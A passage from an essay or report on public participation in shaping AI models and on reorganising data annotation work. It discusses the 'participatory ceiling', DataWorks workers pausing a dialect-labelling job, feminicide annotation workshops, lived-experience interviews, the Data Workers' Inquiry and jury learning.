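Unlike annotators, public participants gave their own opinions, and nobody marked them wrong for departing from a client's guidelines. Anthropic came closest to giving participants what Coyne calls authority, because it put the top-scoring statements into the model without picking its favourites. But this was an experiment. By Arnstein's standard, all of these exercises are consultation, because the companies could choose whether to use the results in a product.

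### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues use the term "participatory ceiling" for the limit on how far affected communities can shape a model intended for almost every use. They give two reasons for this ceiling and argue that better surveys would not remove it.

Corporate control is one limit on what public input exercises can decide. Building a large model takes so much data and computing power that a few companies make most of the decisions, and they have little incentive to let others take part. They answer to shareholders, often deny liability for what customers do with their models, and worry that community partners might criticise them in public.

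The other reason would remain even if a government or a university owned the model. People know most about the places where they live and work, like the teacher who could judge a tutoring tool for her own classroom, but a general model is not tied to any one place. Each community would also have to compete with many others for the same developer's attention.

The public's constitution measurably changed a general model's behaviour, so people's answers can have an effect. The ceiling is on their power and the usefulness of their knowledge. Abiri wants public institutions to set the principles for general models, while Suresh and colleagues doubt that participation at that level can ever be enough. Each view suits some questions better than others. A legislature needs no specialist experience to decide whether chatbots may flirt with children, but it would need something like a midwife's experience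 to write useful rules for a maternity ward.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose adding two layers above the general model, which they call the foundation. The "subfloor" is a shared set of data, tuned models, audits and rules for one field, such as healthcare. Nonprofits, unions, local governments or community groups would ideally own it. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

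One of their hypothetical cases is software that listens to a medical appointment, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. It might misunderstand some accents, repeat stereotypes or get a medical detail wrong, and some patients might not want it in the room. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. Patient organisations collect speech from the communities they represent. A group in a mostly Black community records African American Language and asks Black midwives which harms to look for in maternity care. A group for Asian American immigrants records other accents and identifies risks in mental health care.
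2. The organisations pool their recordings to tune a shared speech model, and design regular audits that cover both sets of risks.
3. Patients and staff at a particular hospital read the audits and decide whether they want the tool. If they do, they add local tests and ways to opt out.

Participants would gain control over the data and the right to refuse the system, both of which annotators rarely have. The shared layer also saves work, because a small clinic could not gather enough recordings on its own to test every accent.

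The proposal would be difficult to carry out. The patient organisations would need money, technical staff and a way to settle disputes between them. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a subfloor with a broad remit, such as the whole English language, could become as centralised as the companies. Responsibility could also be unclear if the software left a drug allergy out of a patient's notes, because the developer, the patient groups and the hospital would all have had a part in it.

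The proposal also leaves a gap because many people use a general chatbot directly. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about her chest pain instead of using a hospital's tool, no patient group or hospital committee has decided how it should answer. The developer's general rules matter most to her, and the proposal does least to change who writes those.

### Why companies rarely do more

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked in the AI industry, about public participation in commercial AI. Most had a particular interest in the subject, but few could describe a project they had worked on themselves. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outside experts, not members of the public.

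Interviewees said participation took time and money, and its benefits were hard to measure. Many of their colleagues had no background in social science and had never worked with community groups. Often nobody was responsible for organising it, and employees who took it on got little recognition. Some interviewees also worried about exploiting people. One said a company could talk to "some Black people" and then treat the conversation as proof that it was being fair. The same interviewee recalled a team being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

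The interviews also support the second half of the participatory ceiling argument. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. Another said product teams got much clearer feedback because they had specific goals for the conversation.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 invitations to get these 12 interviews, which they finished in January 2023, before the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises. Some of the obstacles may have become smaller since then. For instance, interviewees said companies had no incentive to publish their methods, because doing so might reveal commercial secrets or attract bad publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have now both published their methods and data.

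Participants' pay is probably not the main expense. Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost a company $160,000. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, 25 times as much. Staff time, product delays or a promise to accept an answer the company dislikes could cost far more than participants' pay.

### The case against wider participation

Participants' lack of expertise is a difficulty. Anthropic's researchers had problems with their data in early trials, so they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so a filter like this could exclude many people whom AI would later affect. OpenAI's participants considered each reply in isolation, and might judge a piece of erotica without thinking about children's safety. Information and time for discussion could help with both problems, but would make the exercise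 more expensive and harder to run with large numbers of people.

Unrepresentative turnout is another problem, and having more participants does not solve it. Anthropic's 81,000 respondents all used Claude and had chosen to take part, so they are a worse guide to public opinion than the 1,002 people it recruited. Quotas help only with characteristics organisers measure, such as age or income. Participation also takes time, and Suresh and colleagues warn that it can burden people who are already disadvantaged.

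The hardest problem is conflict between different publics. Huang and colleagues say that a constitution written by Americans is unlikely to reflect what people elsewhere want. They could invite people from other countries, but each added group would make their scoring formula stricter. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach the cutoff of 0.723, and with ten it needs about 97%. Very few statements would pass, and those would probably be too bland to settle anything. If the organisers lowered the cutoff, some groups would be subject to rules that most of their members had rejected.

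People may accept a rule they dislike if they think the procedure was fair, which is one of the arguments Huang and colleagues give for their method. This argument is more convincing for Americans who had an equal chance to vote than for people in other countries who did not.

OpenAI has suggested that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults for people with different values. This could work for matters such as tone, or how a chatbot discusses religion with its user. It would not work for a rule against helping people write scams, because the victims have an interest in the rule whichever defaults the scammer chooses.

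## Can annotation work be reorganised to give workers and communities a say?

In a few projects, annotators have rewritten the categories they use, stopped a job they thought was harmful, or kept ownership of what they made. Most of these annotators had more power over the work than people who take part in companies' public consultations. But none of the projects trained a general-purpose chatbot, and most involved about a hundred people or fewer.

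### Refusing a task

DataWorks is a small data company inside an American university. It hires adults from groups that are under-represented in computing, pays them a salary with health insurance, and lets them talk to clients directly. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when DataWorks' workers objected to a project.

One DataWorks client, a researcher at another institution, wanted the workers to mark short statements as African American Vernacular English or not. Some statements came from social media and others from an algorithm that the client already knew was flawed. The client chose DataWorks because its workers, who were all Black Americans at the time, were likely to know the dialect.

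The workers replied that they knew a Southern vernacular and could not speak for Chicago or Los Angeles. Many of the statements were sexual, homophobic or racist. The workers also doubted the project's purpose and asked, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" They put the work on hold until the client answered their concerns, and DataWorks kept paying them.

The client agreed to filter out profanity, and added a "concerning" option and a comment box to the form. Several months later, a second batch still contained offensive text, and the workers objected again. This time the lead investigator met them, tightened the filter and agreed to sign a data use agreement that the workers would write, setting out what the data could and could not be used for. They finished the job only after she had signed it.

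Few annotators have had this much influence over a client, but DiSalvo and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements are nearly impossible to enforce without a law or policy behind them. The refusal also depended on a sympathetic client and a reserve fund, and the delays still put pressure on DataWorks' finances. The workers have since gained more control. DataWorks now promotes its managers from among them and has turned down several similar projects.

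### Workshops that revised the categories

At DataWorks, the client wrote the categories and the workers forced changes. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) instead invited annotators to revise the categories from the start. The team wanted to label good and bad reporting in news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, and the labels might later support a tool for journalists. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers.

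The researchers drafted a list of categories from published reporting guidelines. Participants then added others, such as one for passive sentences that play down the killer's responsibility. They also supplied articles from their own regions and discussed what tools, if any, the project should build. They could conclude that AI had no useful role, an option that none of the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review gave participants.

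A single list of categories for everyone proved impractical. The researchers had used "passionate outburst" as an English example of sensational language, but in Spanish it became "crimen pasional" ("crime of passion"), a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached what the paper calls a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement on categories for one purpose. The English speakers came from countries as different as Nepal and Kenya, and found it harder to agree. A company that sells one chatbot worldwide would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

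The researchers struggled to decide how to pay people. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered. For the second round, they paid participants $60, or $100 if they led a small group. Then 28 people annotated articles at home, averaging about 15 each. The researchers considered paying by the article or by the hour, but worried that this would reward productivity and ignore how much harder the material was for some people than for others. They settled on $40 for everyone, plus $50 to $150 for those who annotated at least five articles. Someone who annotated 60 articles earned at most $190, or about $3.20 an article, while someone who annotated one earned $40.

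Gao and colleagues also considered asking participants how they should be paid, but decided against it because university budgets and payment rules left little room for change. They did not want to burden people with a consultation that could not affect much. This was considerate, but it meant that participants, who could rewrite the categories, had no say over their pay. Some payments arrived late. Most feedback about pay was positive, though the researchers note that people with complaints may have kept quiet.

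### Drawing out lived experience

Workshops take months to organise. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a much quicker way to bring annotators' own experience into their labels. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific and asked each to rate the harm of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Half of the participants had relevant experience, such as having migrated.

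Sixty participants first read a short story on the same theme, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot asked them up to five questions about their connection to it, and a model turned their answers into a first-person narrative that they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without these steps.

| | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
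| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Ratings of "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Relevance to the annotator's identity, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Median length of session | 51 minutes | 44 minutes |

The interview made annotators disagree more, whereas ordinary training aims to make them agree. It also changed the reasons they gave. In a sample of 240 written explanations, 51% of those from interviewed annotators drew on their own position or knowledge, compared with 21% of the others. Recruiting people with relevant experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings. A company that hires a diverse workforce and then trains it hastily on a rulebook may therefore learn little from that diversity.

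The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently, so the effect on ordinary material would probably be smaller. The interviewed annotators knew that the study was about lived experience and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The fall in agreement is also less consistent than the table suggests. The paper reports it within the religion and gender posts but not within the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants rated.

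Several participants told the chatbot about discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Munir and colleagues describe the emotional effort of sharing this as a burden on workers. They limited the interview to five turns and say they did not press people who gave little detail on sensitive subjects. However, the chatbot's general rule was to ask for a specific memory whenever a reply had fewer than 12 words.

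The interview may make labels richer, but the annotators who made these disclosures got no say over the posts, the scale or the use of the data. They earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, and the researchers set all the categories and are releasing the data. Delgado and colleagues report that design scholars use the term "pseudo-participation" for asking people only to select or evaluate options that others have fixed.

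### Research and records by workers

The Data Workers' Inquiry puts workers in charge of research into their own workplaces. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Kauffman, the former Mechanical Turk worker, is one of the organisers. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues and produced 21 works, such as podcasts, comics and films. The organisers paid them €35 an hour, an entry-level researcher's wage in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours. The workers own what they made and are named as its authors unless they prefer to be anonymous.

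Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan annotator whose secrecy agreement kept her from naming a company that owed her money, made an animated film about data work in Latin America. She and her peers decided not to name any platforms in it. Content moderators for Meta in Germany did name their employer, despite their secrecy agreements. They recorded their podcast in German so their accents in English would not identify them, and had their voices distorted. One of the organisers later read their demands at a hearing at the European Parliament.

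The project also led to an unplanned fund that paid for passports and tickets for 11 women. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator in Nairobi, set it up with the organisers after she learned, while researching the treatment of migrant women, that some dismissed workers could not afford to go home. But her interviews about sexual violence retraumatised her, and the organisers brought in a therapist.

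Paying workers properly for this kind of research depends on outside money. In an account on the Data Workers' Inquiry website, Miceli recalls that funders were sceptical and that recruitment was slow at first. The organisers also chose people already involved in organising, so the works are not a representative sample of data workers' views. The works let workers speak publicly about their jobs but give them no control over a model's labels.

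A union can share control of research on data work from the start. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), members of the African Content Moderators Union met researchers from PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, every week for seven months. Together they mapped the companies in the industry and designed a survey, adjusting its wage brackets to local salaries.

Documentation deals more directly with the labels. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years working with data workers at outsourcing companies in Bulgaria and Argentina to design records of how a dataset was made. They held 33 interviews and five design workshops. The study's central idea is the "boundary object", a document that different groups can use for different purposes while its core content stays the same. A record of the face-sorting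 job in Sofia, for instance, could state that the client had chosen the ethnic groups and that some faces fitted none of them. An engineer could use it to explain the model's mistakes, and an annotator could use it to question the instructions.

A record does not oblige the client to change anything, though. Miceli and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that documentation can also become a long-term business asset, because it preserves practical knowledge about the work. An annotator who writes down what she has learned about difficult cases may make it easier for her employer to replace her.

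### Data that a community controls

The Māori recordings that Birhane and colleagues describe came from a campaign by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster. Contributors took part mainly to help keep the language alive rather than for a wage. They read set phrases aloud, so there were few categories to disagree about. Te Hiku holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of releasing it for anyone to use. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, also works on behalf of its members' own communities.

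Because these groups own their data, a company that wants the recordings has to ask, and the community can refuse. The DataWorks agreement gave no such control. Owners have the most control when their data are scarce. Te Hiku could bargain over hours of spoken Māori, but a group of annotators who compared English chatbot answers would have much less to bargain with, because a developer could easily buy more comparisons.

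Community projects also create work for the people who run them. People from many countries contributed to *World Wide Dishes*, a dataset about food. According to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), all of the dataset's organisers also served as community ambassadors, and nine of them wrote reflections afterwards. These accounts are useful, but like most of the evidence on participatory annotation, they come from people who ran the project.

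### Who chooses the jury?

Jury learning leaves the annotators' work unchanged and lets a developer decide later whose judgements should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The software picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

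Suppose 15% of the annotators in a large dataset are Irish, and the model predicts that all of them would object to the wedding joke about Irish drinking and nobody else would. A majority vote of all the annotators would pass the joke. If the developer gives Irish annotators 7 of the 12 jury seats, 58% of the jury objects and the joke fails. With 5 seats, 42% objects and it passes.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for detecting toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual ratings had an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

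Every majority vote already has a jury, though nobody picked it deliberately, and the method makes that hidden choice visible. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict. But the annotators do not choose the jury, know that they are on it or discuss the case. Someone who labelled a few hundred comments could have her predicted vote counted on millions more, without further pay or a chance to change her mind.

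Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A less well-intentioned company could try several juries and keep the one that removed the fewest profitable posts. Gordon and colleagues suggest that juries could be selected democratically. A forum's members might vote on the jury's makeup and publish it. That would give the members a real say, but the annotators would have one only if they could also refuse to serve.

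### The cost of more voice

The table compares the four projects that organised paid work in a new way.

| | Who set the categories? | Who got paid? | Who controlled the result? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataWorks | The client, with changes the workers demanded | Salaried workers, including during the stoppage | The client, under terms the workers wrote | 13 workers hired in all |
| Feminicide workshops | Researchers, then participants | Participants after the first workshop | Researchers, who are testing methods on the dataset; the paper's main text does not assign ownership | 79 people |
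| Lived-experience interviews | Researchers | All annotators, by the hour | Researchers | 104 people |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | Workers, for their own research | Workers, at €35 an hour | Workers | 25 people |

Giving annotators more say takes more time. Gao and colleagues write that a task researchers could outsource and finish in a week might instead take months. But a large company can often afford the annotators' extra hours. The interview added about eight minutes to a session. Interviewing each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors once would cost roughly $200,000 if they were paid $50 an hour, far less than Mercor pays them in a single day. Delays, organisers' time and the risk that annotators say no are probably bigger obstacles.

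It is less clear whether these methods would work for general-purpose models. The workshop participants already shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. Rubrics may be the most promising route, since a model can apply one list of criteria to thousands of answers. People who support survivors of domestic violence could draft a rubric for how a chatbot should respond to someone in danger, try it on real answers and revise it together, much as the workshop participants did with their categories. A small group's decisions could then affect a very large model, if the developer agreed to use them.

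Giving workers more say can also give them more unpaid or unwanted responsibility. During the dialect project, the client's lead investigator suggested that the DataWorks staff translate statements as well as label them. The staff refused because they "could not represent all Black people". Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed suggest that platforms could reuse an annotator's personal narrative across many tasks and monitor whether it still influences her judgements. That could turn her experience of discrimination into another performance target on a platform that already tracks mouse movements and can close accounts without explanation.

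Workers therefore need job security before they are consulted. The *Consensus Trap* review by Munir and colleagues argues that workers with insecure jobs already tailor their labels to the client. If so, a comment box is unlikely to bring out their honest views, because a frank comment could lose them the next project. The DataWorks staff could hold out for a signed agreement because they were on a salary and their employer supported the stoppage.
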